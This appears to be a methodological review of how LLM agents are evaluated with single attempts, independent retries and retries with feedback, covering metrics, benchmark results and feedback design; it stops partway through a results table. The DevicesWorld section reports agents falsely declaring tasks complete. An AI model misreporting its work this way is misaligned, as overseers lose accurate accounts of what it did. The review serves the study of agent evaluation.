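# Single-attempt and closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents

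## What single-attempt and closed-loop tests measure

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, search files, call other programs and read the results. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In a single-attempt evaluation, the agent submits one solution and cannot revise it after it is scored. In a closed-loop evaluation, the agent receives the results of its earlier work and can use them to try again. The two kinds of evaluation can rank agents differently even on the same tasks, because a closed-loop score also depends on what an agent does after a mistake.

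An agent is defined partly by the loop it runs in. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes one pass through this loop. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from memory, reasons, plans, chooses an action and carries it out with a tool. The tool's output goes into memory, and the next pass starts from there.

### A program that writes to the wrong file

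In *EvoLink-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents long series of office, programming and research tasks. In one programming task, an agent called Hermes, running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to build the path of a log file. Hermes joined the directory name and the file name without adding a slash between them. This works when the directory is written as `logs/`, but `logs` produces `logstask_func.log` instead of the required `logs/task_func.log`. Hermes tested its code only with a directory name that ended in a slash, so its tests missed the bug. All three of its submissions contained the bug, and the task earned 0.15 points out of 1.

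Each complete submission is an attempt, usually called a trial when every attempt runs a simulation or an experiment. The program that scored the attempts is the verifier. It is also a hidden evaluator, because Hermes could not see its checks. A round consists of one attempt, the feedback on it and the revision that follows. Self-verification is the testing Hermes did before it submitted, and its trajectory is the ordered record of everything it did.

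The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, keeps the history, passes on feedback and sets limits such as the three submissions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, and an agent harness, which lets the model act. Hermes is an agent harness. The same guide notes that an agent's score always reflects the model and its harness together, so the 0.15 does not measure DeepSeek V4 Flash alone.

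### Four abilities, one verdict

An agent needs four abilities to turn the first failed submission into a working program. It has to diagnose the failure by noticing that something is wrong, tracing it to the line that builds the path, and working out that a separator is missing. It has to keep a record of what it has tried, or the third attempt may repeat the first. It has to change strategy, which here could mean testing a directory name without the slash or building the path with Python's `os.path.join`, instead of tidying some other part of the function. And it has to stop at the right time, so that it doesn't submit code it has barely tested or keep changing code that already works.

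Hermes failed at diagnosis. Chen and colleagues attribute the failed recovery as much to the test case as to the code, because no test supplied the input that triggers the failure. Hermes never found the cause, so we don't know whether it would have chosen a good repair if it had.

A pass can be just as uninformative. DeepSeek Harness, another agent running on the same model, used `os.path.join` on this task and got full marks, but this score doesn't measure its diagnosis because there was no bug to find. Passes that follow a failure also come about in different ways. In the successful retries that Chen and colleagues describe, one agent read files from earlier accepted work, another kept a partial repair that was already correct, and another went back for a fact it had missed.

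A failing result leaves out as much as a passing one. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models feedback after every failed attempt and found that some resubmitted the same answer unchanged. Other revisions addressed everything in the feedback but broke requirements that had passed before. The verifier marks both as failures. Resubmitting the same answer suggests that the model had trouble changing strategy, while breaking earlier requirements suggests that it may have kept poor track of what already worked. Only the trajectory could show whether either explanation is right.

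An agent can fail by stopping too early or by running out of budget before it finishes. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, sorted failed runs by how they ended. For GPT-5.5, 75.0% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete when it was not. Claude Opus 4.8 also made such false declarations, but 39.1% of its failed runs ended because the budget ran out. Both failures score zero, even though they need different fixes.

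This is why several recent studies grade the trajectory as well as the result. *AgentLens* (2026) compared coding agents' trajectories with processes known to lead to good solutions. Among failed runs, 54.9% had stayed fairly close to such a process and gone wrong at a local point, while 45.1% had strayed earlier or more completely. Some passing runs scored badly on process. *AgentLens* calls these "Lucky Passes", though an unusual but sound method could presumably be labeled this way too. *FeatureArc* (2026) uses plainer labels, which record the strongest check the agent ran before finishing, whether it stopped after a successful check or dismissed a failure, and whether it missed an earlier failure, noticed it without repairing it, or repaired it.

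Even over many tasks, a pass rate that includes retries combines first-attempt success with later recovery. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on *EvoLink-Bench*, the agent OpenCode passed 64.10% of its task runs on the first submission and DeepSeek Harness passed 62.87%. After up to two retries, DeepSeek Harness led with 74.36% to OpenCode's 69.03%. Chen and colleagues do not conclude from the larger gain that DeepSeek Harness uses feedback better, because each agent retries only the tasks it failed, and those differ between agents. Across all five agents tested with this model, only 327 of the 1,321 retried runs eventually passed.

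### Four things called "multi-turn"

Papers on this subject often describe their tests as "multi-turn", and the word covers at least four different set-ups.

A single attempt can contain a long series of tool calls. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a turn starts with a user's message and ends with the agent's reply, and the tool calls in between are steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "turn" for one action and the environment's response to it, which is much closer to a step.

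One experiment shows how much of a loop can occur within a single attempt. The researchers compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks with many actions. Both versions chose their next action from the same situations. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid, the trained version made the better choice in 42.8% of ordinary situations, but in 65.7% when the researchers had inserted a wrong action just before. On a coding task, the figures were 46.8% and 67.3%. Training had mostly taught the model to recover from errors, and it could do so without a verifier rejecting a submission.

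An agent may run its own loop before it submits anything. Hermes, for example, wrote code, tested it, and submitted it after the tests passed. A single-attempt benchmark that allows tools therefore measures the result of this inner loop. The agent lacks only the verifier's verdict, which could reveal that its own tests checked the wrong things.

Seq@K is the share of tasks that a model solves within K successive attempts, with feedback after each failure. The task stays the same, and the agent knows that the verifier rejected its last answer. Pass@K also uses repeated attempts, but they are independent, so no attempt draws on an earlier one. Yen and colleagues argue that success in ordinary tool-use benchmarks depends jointly on planning, tool use, keeping track of the situation and using feedback, and that feedback on whole attempts isolates the last of these. Seq@K does put more emphasis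 on using feedback, but it doesn't fully isolate it, since a model that solves the task on its first attempt also scores.

Other tests set successive tasks in a persistent workspace. In *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent builds a program over 5 to 15 "rounds", each of which adds or changes a requirement. The files carry over, so an early design choice constrains everything that follows. Each round is a new instruction, not a retry. A failure ends the run, and all later rounds count as zero. Shen and colleagues chose this rule because letting the agent continue would mix the skill of rescuing a broken program with that of keeping a working one intact.

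Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78.9% of rounds in isolation, where it started each one from a correct reference version of the earlier work. When it had to build on its own work, it scored 44.0, even with credit for the best of four runs at each round. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which gives no credit for any round after the first failure, including rounds the agent might have solved. The ranking also changed, with Opus 4.6 first on isolated rounds and third on continuous work.

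Benchmarks of this kind differ in what they count as a turn. In *ClawMark* (2026), a turn is a whole simulated working day with many tool calls. In *UserSWE* (2026), it is a turn in a conversation with a simulated user about a piece of software. Of the four leading agents on *UserSWE*, GPT-6-Astra had resolved the fewest tasks through the third turn and the most by the eighth. All four finished within six points of one another, so the change in ranking is among agents with similar scores, but a one-turn test would not have shown it.

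The most ambitious closed-loop set-up tests learning across separate episodes. After one task, the agent saves something, such as a note, a reusable procedure or a changed prompt, and the test is whether it then does better on a different task. *EvoLink-Bench* measures this with probes, which are unseen tasks of a kind the agent has practised earlier in the series. For one agent, Adaptive Auto-Harness, switching on these updates raised the average over all the practical tasks by 1.23 points and the average over the final probes by 13.27. There were no repeated runs, so the exact sizes mean little, but the gap between them shows that an overall average can hide what happens on later tasks. Retries within a task do not measure this learning, because the agent saves any lessons only after its last submission. It can repair a program on its third attempt and carry nothing over to the next task.

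"Closed-loop evaluation" has a second meaning. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, use it for a practice in which the evaluation itself is revised. They ran an inner loop that audits the evidence, rules and metrics behind the scores, and proposed an outer loop that turns findings into fixes to the agent. In one audit, they found that their automated judges had received only about 6% of the text of long reports. Once the judges received the full text, the average score of the same 20 reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Such a loop improves the measuring instrument but doesn't give the agent a second try at its task.

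### Early history, 2021 to 2023

Closed-loop testing grew out of pass@k, a metric without feedback between attempts. It measures the share of problems that at least one of k independent samples solves. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with unit tests, and used it to measure pass@k for the model Codex. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues offered repeated sampling as an approximation of how programmers try, fail and fix their code, but the approximation is rough because no sample uses feedback from an earlier failure.

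*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a feedback loop. Its agent tried a task, received an evaluation, wrote a short reflection on what went wrong and kept it in memory for the next try. In a text-based game of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials. For programming, it wrote up to six unit tests of its own, revised its code against them and then submitted once, so the result still counted as pass@1. It scored 91.0% on HumanEval, compared with 80.1% for plain GPT-4. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it scored 77.1%, slightly below plain GPT-4's 80.1%, because more of the programs that passed its own tests were wrong (16.3%, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval).

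Shinn and colleagues also tested parts of the loop separately on 50 hard Rust problems, in an early attempt to find out which parts improve results. The base model solved 60% of the problems and the full method 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the figure stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, partly because the agent could not tell when its code was correct and kept making harmful edits instead of stopping. The gain and the drop were each only four problems, so the results are suggestive at best.

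In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafted an answer, criticised it and revised it for at most four iterations, with no outside evaluation. The preference score for GPT-4's responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6% in dialogue writing, but its solve rate in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model could not find its own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, gains in mathematics rose above five points.

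Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much such outside help had inflated earlier results. Several earlier experiments had ended the loop once the model's answer was correct, which protected right answers from revision. With that rule, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When GPT-4 had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer, it fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense after one round. The GPT-4 figures rest on 200 questions, so the fall to 89.0% amounts to 13 answers, but every model they tested got worse.

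That result describes 2023 models that were only prompted to review their work. Researchers have since trained models to correct themselves, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists SCoRe and S²R among these methods. But the older pattern still appeared in late 2025. *RefineBench* (2025) gave language models 1,000 problems in 11 domains and let them revise for five turns. Most improved little when revising on their own but a great deal with guided feedback. Reasoning models also struggled, because they kept fixing aspects they had already addressed and did not address the others.

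## Comparing one attempt, independent retries and retries with feedback

An agent that gets five tries at each task will usually solve more tasks than one that gets a single try, even if it learns nothing between tries. Before crediting feedback with an improvement, an evaluator needs to know how many tasks the same agent would have solved by starting from scratch each time. Pass@K measures this, Seq@K measures how many tasks the agent solves with feedback between tries, and Pass^k measures how reliably it repeats a success.

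### The formulas

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of solving a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

and the chance that all k attempts succeed is

Pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks.

With feedback, the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. Let h₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed and the agent has seen the feedback, and so on. For one task,

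Seq@K = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

If the feedback has no effect, every h equals p and Seq@K equals Pass@K. Useful feedback raises the later values of h, and misleading feedback lowers them. A Seq@K score is therefore specific to the kind of feedback used. Yen and colleagues treat it as undefined unless the evaluator also fixes the verifier, prompt, sampling settings and number of attempts.

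Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. Putting c/n into the Pass@K formula gives an answer that is too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out the usual remedy, which is to take every possible group of K attempts from the n recorded ones and find the share of groups with at least one success:

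Pass@K ≈ 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten attempts and three successes, 21 of the 252 groups of five attempts contain no success, so the estimate is 92%. If the true success rate is 30%, ten attempts will sometimes produce more than three successes and sometimes fewer. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 83%, which is the true chance of at least one success in five attempts.

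The matching estimate for Pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses this estimate but warns that it gives the chance that k new attempts would all succeed only if the attempts are independent and run under identical conditions. Meeting those conditions takes some engineering when agents change their environment, because a customer record left altered by one attempt changes the task for the next.

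### A rising curve without any learning

If an agent has a 30% chance of solving each benchmark task on each attempt, it will solve about 83% of the tasks within five independent attempts. The share of tasks solved rises steeply over those attempts even though the agent remembers nothing from one to the next.

If the agent instead has a 60% chance on half the benchmark's tasks and no chance on the rest, its first-attempt score is still 30%, but it solves only about 49% of the tasks within five attempts.

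| Attempts | Pass@K, all tasks at 30% | Pass@K, half at 60%, half at 0% | Pass^k, all tasks at 30% | Pass^k, half at 60%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 0.2% | 4% |

The second benchmark can also make an agent appear to get worse when it hasn't. Out of 100 tasks, the agent solves 30 on the first attempt and 12 of the remaining 70 on the second, so its success rate on unsolved tasks drops from 30% to 17%. The rate drops because the tasks still in the pool are harder for the agent than the ones it has already solved.

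An evaluator has to run the independent retries to get the retry baseline. It can't be calculated from the first-attempt score, because that score doesn't show how difficulty varies across tasks.

### Running the three arms

The full comparison has three arms: one attempt, K independent attempts, and K successive attempts with feedback. The difference between the first two arms measures the value of extra attempts, and the difference between the last two measures the value of feedback.

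Whether feedback appears to help can depend on the baseline. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small coding models on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of them on its first attempt. It solved 68.8% with up to eight retries that showed it the failed program and the test output, and 74.9% with the same number of retries from the original prompt. Retries with feedback therefore scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than independent retries, which also used about half as many output tokens (63,000 instead of 129,000).

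The difference nearly vanished with a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 82.0% with independent retries and 81.0% with feedback. Verma attributes the harm from feedback to models making small edits to a bad first program instead of starting over. Across six model configurations, the harm shrank as first attempts improved, so it may well not apply to today's much stronger models, but evaluations of those models still need to include independent retries.

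Two details of the design are worth copying. All the arms started from the same first attempts, so luck on the first attempt could not favour any of them. The retries also used some randomness in sampling. Without it, the model returned the same program every time, so independent retries could not have helped.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports a better result for feedback. On HumanEval, successive repair matched or beat five independent samples for three of four models, and it used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. But only the independent arm used sampling randomness, so feedback was not the only difference between the two. In 2023, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* compared the two approaches at equal sample budgets and found that repair was not always better, especially when budgets were small.

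### What to hold equal

Matching the number of attempts is the simplest option, but attempts don't all use the same amount of compute. A retry with feedback usually has to read the earlier attempts and the comments on them, so its prompt grows each round, while independent retries reuse a short prompt. But an arm that succeeds sooner can stop sooner, so the evaluator should let both arms stop at the first success and record how much compute each one used.

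Matching tokens accounts for this if all tokens are counted. Verma's figures cover only output tokens, so they leave out the longer prompts. Aphale and Singh (2026) counted both prompt and output tokens in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*. Matching spending is closest to what a user cares about, although prices change and the total should include any separate model that writes the feedback.

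*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to divide a fixed token budget: one long run or ten shorter ones. Each run could contain several submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ten short runs raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse than with one long run. There were only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each one changes the score by about eight points. Still, it makes sense that ten short runs overtook one long run at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, because each FrontierMath attempt needs far more work to make progress.

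Either arm can therefore do better at an equal budget, depending on the budget's size. The safest way to report the comparison is to plot each arm's success against the total budget it used.

Some experiments include a baseline between independent retries and retries with full feedback, in which the agent remembers its earlier attempts but gets no guidance. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave models up to ten attempts at olympiad mathematics problems. Retrying without guidance added 20.7 points to first-attempt accuracy. The gain was 24.7 points when the model wrote its own feedback and 36.9 points with feedback from the best available teacher model. Retrying without feedback therefore produced more than half of the largest gain. The 36.9-point figure is probably slightly high, since it uses whichever teacher worked best for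 each model.

Retries with feedback can beat independent retries even if the agent hasn't understood its mistake. Aphale and Singh took 252 failed programs for a simulated robot arm and gave a model five retries on each. With written advice matched to the failure, the model succeeded in 85.3% of cases, compared with 68.3% for independent retries, and the lead was still 14.7 points at an equal budget of 5,000 tokens. But the model did just as well, at 86.1%, with advice written for a different kind of failure. The advice seems to have helped because it was good advice about the task, and the model could have used it before it failed. Comparing a single attempt, independent retries and retries with feedback can show that a loop is worth having, but not which part of the loop caused the improvement.

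### Best of five against ten rounds of revision

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable prediction model for datasets from published scientific studies, without using pretrained models. A score of 0 means the prediction model did no better than a trivial rule, such as always guessing the average, and 1 means it matched the deep learning method in the original paper. On nine tasks, the researchers varied how much time and how many attempts Claude had.

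| Design | Limit on running time | Runs per task | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30 minutes | 5 | 0.88 |
| One longer attempt | 150 minutes | 3 | 0.88 |
| Best of five attempts | 30 minutes each | Picked from the single attempts | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 30 minutes per round | 3 | 0.92 |
| Revision for five hours | 30 minutes per round, at most 50 rounds | 2 | 0.96 |

The longer attempt and the best of five were allowed the same total running time, but only the best of five improved the result, by 0.02. Best of five is a stricter measure than Pass@5 because the attempt to submit was chosen using the agent's own validation scores, so a better attempt might not be selected.

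The iterative arms scored highest, but ten rounds could take up to five hours of running time, compared with two and a half for the best of five. The study has no best-of-ten arm, so we can't separate the effect of revision from the effect of more time. It also covered only nine tasks, and none of the gains over a single attempt was statistically significant (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.16). The material available to the agents also differed between arms. Agents in the longer and iterative arms could read documentation that gave the published score for most tasks, and in two of the five-hour runs the agent used published scores to estimate how well it was doing. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of computing time. At most, the order of the scores is consistent with iteration helping.

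### How feedback changed the rankings

Yen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of Pass@K and Seq@K so far, testing 16 models on seven benchmark variants, though not every model on every benchmark.

On AdvancedIF, which tests whether models follow complicated instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 50.0% of the tasks within five attempts when retries were independent, the lowest score of seven models. With feedback, it solved all of them and tied for first place. Feedback also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 33.3 points to 6.7.

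On HumanEval Pro, by contrast, the gap between the best and worst of four models grew from 10.8 points with independent retries to 51.7 with feedback. In this benchmark, models write a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 35.8% and 34.2% within five independent attempts. When they could see details of the tests they had failed, Sonnet reached 97.5% and DeepSeek 57.5%.

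I find the HumanEval Pro result much more informative than the AdvancedIF result. On AdvancedIF, four of the seven models reached 100% with feedback and the other three reached at least 93%. With 30 tasks, a gap of 6.7 points is a difference of two tasks. The models may still differ in how well they use feedback, but the test was too easy to show it once they had feedback. On HumanEval Pro, scores had plenty of room to rise or fall, and the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from 12.5 to 52.5 points. The gap also widened on MBPP Pro, a similar coding benchmark, from 18.5 points to 31.1, but the interval for that change includes zero.

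The feedback included test details that the independent arm never had. In 15 of the original 100 coding tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt did not name, so a model could pass only by guessing the name or reading it in the feedback. Yen and colleagues removed those tasks, but the remaining tasks may have less obvious gaps in their instructions. Some of the improvement between Pass@5 and Seq@5 could therefore come from feedback that supplied missing instructions. That alone wouldn't explain why four models that all received such details had such different results.

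### Choosing a model with a short trial

A changed ranking matters most to someone choosing a model. To test this, Yen and colleagues imagined a user who tries four models on a few coding tasks, picks the best one by either Pass@5 or Seq@3 (a short version of the feedback loop), and then uses it with feedback on new tasks. The table shows the results with ten trial tasks.

| Benchmark | Method of choosing | Cost of the trial | Chosen model's later Seq@5 |
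|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro | Pass@5 | $0.41 | 90.2% |
| MBPP Pro | Seq@3 | $0.38 | 98.4% |
| HumanEval Pro | Pass@5 | $1.02 | 70.8% |
| HumanEval Pro | Seq@3 | $0.81 | 96.8% |

The costs cover all four models and three repetitions of each task, and spending on a task stops at the first success. Selecting models with Seq@3 gave better choices on both benchmarks, by 8.3 points on MBPP Pro (95% interval 1.8 to 19.9) and 26.0 points on HumanEval Pro (6.8 to 44.7), but it was clearly cheaper only on HumanEval Pro. Allowing a fourth attempt raised the trial's cost without improving the choice of models.

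Unsurprisingly, a trial with feedback predicts later performance with the same feedback. The more useful findings are that three rounds were enough and that the longer prompts didn't make the trial more expensive. The test was limited to four models and two closely related benchmarks, and the models in the three-attempt trials had been told that they had five attempts. Yen and colleagues also didn't try other ways of spending the same money on independent samples.

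Outside coding, the cost comparison is less complete. On CLBench DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, no model solved more than about 14% of tasks within five independent attempts, while Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback. The costs for that benchmark include only the model being tested and not the critic that wrote the feedback, which makes the loop look cheaper than it was.

### Do the two scores measure different abilities?

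Yen and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that Seq@K tracks a different ability from Pass@K. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, Pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 means the two scores rank the pairs identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Much of that agreement comes from first attempts, which are nearly the same under both protocols. For the gains from attempts two to five alone, the correlation was −0.08, which suggests that how much a model gains from more samples does not predict how much it gains from feedback.

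The claim is plausible, but these 26 pairs are weak evidence for it. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, which is consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction. The interval may also be too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent although the same models and benchmarks appear repeatedly.

Independent retries rarely succeeded on most of the benchmarks. Pass@5 was below 8% in 17 of the 26 pairs, and 11 pairs gained nothing after the first attempt. A correlation is not very informative when one of the two quantities barely varies. The coding benchmarks, where both kinds of retry had more room to help, were not included.

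AdvancedIF has the opposite problem. Two Qwen3.6 models started at 66.7% and gained 33.3 points, while Sonnet 4.6 started at 40.0% and gained 60.0. All three finished at 100%, so their gains show only how far they had to go. Cupiał and colleagues use a correction for this, which divides a model's gain by the share of tasks it failed at first:

normalized gain = (final score − first score) / (1 − first score)

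By this measure, all three models score a perfect 1. Applying the same correction to both gains in all 26 published pairs changes the rank correlation from −0.08 to about +0.59. Without AdvancedIF, however, the corrected correlation is about −0.09. The correlation therefore depends on whether the analyst includes AdvancedIF and how they treat its ceiling.

The task sets are also small, with 10 to 60 tasks for each pair. On AdvancedIF, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 43.3% of tasks on the first attempt in the independent arm and 56.7% in the feedback arm, before it had received any feedback. The prompts differed slightly, since the model was told in the feedback arm that it would get feedback after a failure. But the difference of four tasks out of 30 could easily be chance, and it is as large as many of the gains under study.

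Finally, for each pair Yen and colleagues used whichever informative feedback setting gave the highest Seq@5 on the same tasks, which they note makes the scores optimistic. This also makes it hard to separate the model's effect on the score from its critic's. On DKR, for example, Opus 4.7 criticised its own answers, while Gemini 3 Flash answered questions from GPT-5.2. A fairer test would choose the feedback setting on one set of tasks and measure the gains on another, or use the same setting for every model.

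Direct comparisons between models are better evidence that a model's first-attempt skill doesn't always match its ability to use feedback. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 had nearly equal Pass@5 scores on HumanEval Pro but responded very differently to the same kind of feedback. Similarly, Cupiał and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B had higher first-attempt accuracy than Gemma4-31B on three of four benchmarks, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and ended with higher accuracy. We can't tell from the correlation how often such mismatches occur.

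### When every attempt has to succeed

Pass@K and Seq@K both give full credit for one success after several failures. This makes sense for a program that nobody will use until it passes its tests, but much less sense for a refund or an insurance claim, where a failed attempt may already have changed the customer's account.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel bookings and car insurance. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses business software, and a verifier then checks that the right records changed and nothing else did. Each model made 20 independent attempts at every task, and the system restored the original records before each one.

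Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt score, 66.50%, but solved only 47.53% of the tasks on all twenty attempts. Kimi-K3 had a much larger drop, from 57.37% on a single attempt to 17.60% on all twenty. Qwen3.8-27B solved 51.70% of tasks on an average attempt and 89.35% at least once in twenty attempts, but only 10.93% every time.

Li and colleagues describe these as steep drops in reliability, but Opus 5's drop would have been much steeper if it had been equally likely to succeed on every task. With a 66.5% chance on each, the formula for Pass^k gives twenty successes in a row on about 0.03% of tasks. Opus 5 managed this on 241 of the 507, nearly half, because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen's failures were spread over many more tasks that it could sometimes solve. Retries improve the results most on such tasks, but a user who gets only one attempt can't rely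 on the agent to complete them.

Ranking models by reliability can change their order, just as giving them feedback can. In Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on succeeding in all twenty attempts. In one setting of *Bank-World*, a Gemini model solved 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, while a Claude Opus model solved 17. But Opus solved six tasks on all eight attempts, and Gemini solved no task every time.

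## Choosing what the agent is told after a failure

The feedback mode is the rule that determines what an agent is told after a failed attempt. Depending on this rule, the same model can seem almost unable to improve its work or able to correct nearly all of its mistakes. In *RefineBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro met every requirement on 31.3% of problems after revising its answers without guidance, and on 94.7% when given a list of the requirements it had missed.

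### Five feedback modes

The table runs from the least information about the grading to the most.

| Feedback mode | What the agent learns | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | It can solve the task from the instructions alone |
| Its own checks | The results of tests it chose and ran before submitting | It can work out what to test and act on the results |
| Pass or fail | The verifier rejected the attempt | It can find a fault once it knows there is one, or it got lucky on another try |
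| Raw test output | Which checks failed, often with the expected result | It can get from a symptom to a repair |
| Critique written with the grading rubric | Which requirements it missed, and sometimes how to meet them | It can carry out a correction that someone else has worked out |

An agent that repairs its program after reading a critique may be unable to find the same fault when told only that the program failed, so its success with detailed feedback is weak evidence of how it would do with less.

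Evaluators should publish the exact message, because a small addition can change the information the agent has. In their coding experiments, Yen and colleagues used a pass-or-fail message of two short sentences to tell the model that its solution had failed the hidden tests and to ask for a revision. Their test-detail message showed, for at most two of the failed tests, how the test called the program's function, what the program returned and what it should have returned. It also included an instruction not to hard-code those cases. Some other runs used a message with an intermediate level of detail, which gave the test's name and the type of error but no expected output.

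### Five controllers and a hidden evaluator

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) compared the first four modes on the same tasks. The agents write firmware, the software that runs on the small computer inside a device. The benchmark simulates both the computer, an ESP32 chip, and the machine it controls. The simulated machine sends readings as lines of text, such as `SENSE LEVEL 25`, and the firmware answers with commands such as `ACT PUMP ON`. Nothing in the simulation is random, so identical firmware should always get the same result.

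In the easiest of the five tasks, the firmware keeps a tank filled by switching a pump on and off. A heated chamber is harder because its temperature responds with a delay, so the firmware must switch the heater off early to stay below 56 °C. A pressure vessel adds a door sensor. Its firmware must open the vent whenever the door is open, and must never run the compressor with the vent open. A mixing tank has two sensors and two controls that depend on each other, since the heater must stay off when there is too little liquid. The hardest task is a filter tank that goes through filtering, settling and draining. The firmware must get three clear readings before settling starts, wait at least 400 milliseconds before draining, and return to filtering if something disturbs the process.

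Each task comes with a brief in ordinary prose. The hidden evaluator first tests the control logic on its own, then runs the complete firmware against the simulated machine, and a submission must pass both stages. The benchmark requires every hidden check to correspond to something in the brief. If they all do, even detailed feedback shows the agent only which of the stated requirements it missed.

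The four scenarios differ in what the agent can find out:

- In the one-shot scenario, the agent submits once, without the benchmark's testing tools and without feedback.
- In the self-verification scenario, it can build, test and run its firmware as often as it likes before its one submission. García-Carrasco and colleagues treat this as the main test.
- In the pass-or-fail scenario, it can submit repeatedly and sees only whether each submission passed.
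- In the detailed scenario, it can submit repeatedly and sees the results of the hidden tests.

Every run had a limit of one hour.

### How a tank controller passes the wrong tests

The brief for the tank requires the pump to turn on when the level is below 30, turn off when it is above 80, and stay as it was between those levels. The pump must also turn off if a reading is malformed or none arrives for more than 1,000 milliseconds. The agent is supposed to write its own tests and run the firmware at least once before it submits.

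Suppose an agent writes a controller with a single rule, which turns the pump on when the level is below 30 and off otherwise. It tests the controller at 25 and 85, and both tests pass.

| What happens | Required pump state | This controller | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level is 25 | On | On | Yes |
| The level rises to 50 | Still on | Off | No |
| The level reaches 85 | Off | Off | Yes |
| The level falls to 50 | Still off | Off | No |
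| The level is 25, then the sensor goes silent | Off after 1,000 ms | Still on | No |

The controller is wrong in two of the five situations, the middle range and the silent sensor, and in one of them it could overfill the tank. García-Carrasco and colleagues use these two gaps to illustrate how incomplete tests can give an agent a false pass. Hermes also missed the bug in its log-file path because its tests were incomplete.

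In the self-verification scenario, the run ends here. The agent believes it has finished, and the hidden evaluator fails it. With pass-or-fail feedback, the agent would learn that its tests had missed something and could check the brief for a rule it hadn't tested. Detailed feedback could show it that the pump went off at a level of 50. The agent could then fix the code in a line or two, but the fix wouldn't show that it would ever have thought to test that level.

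### Results for seven models

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task in each scenario, for 420 runs in all. Each number in the table is a count of passes out of 15 runs.

| Model | One-shot | Self-verification | Pass or fail | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
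| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
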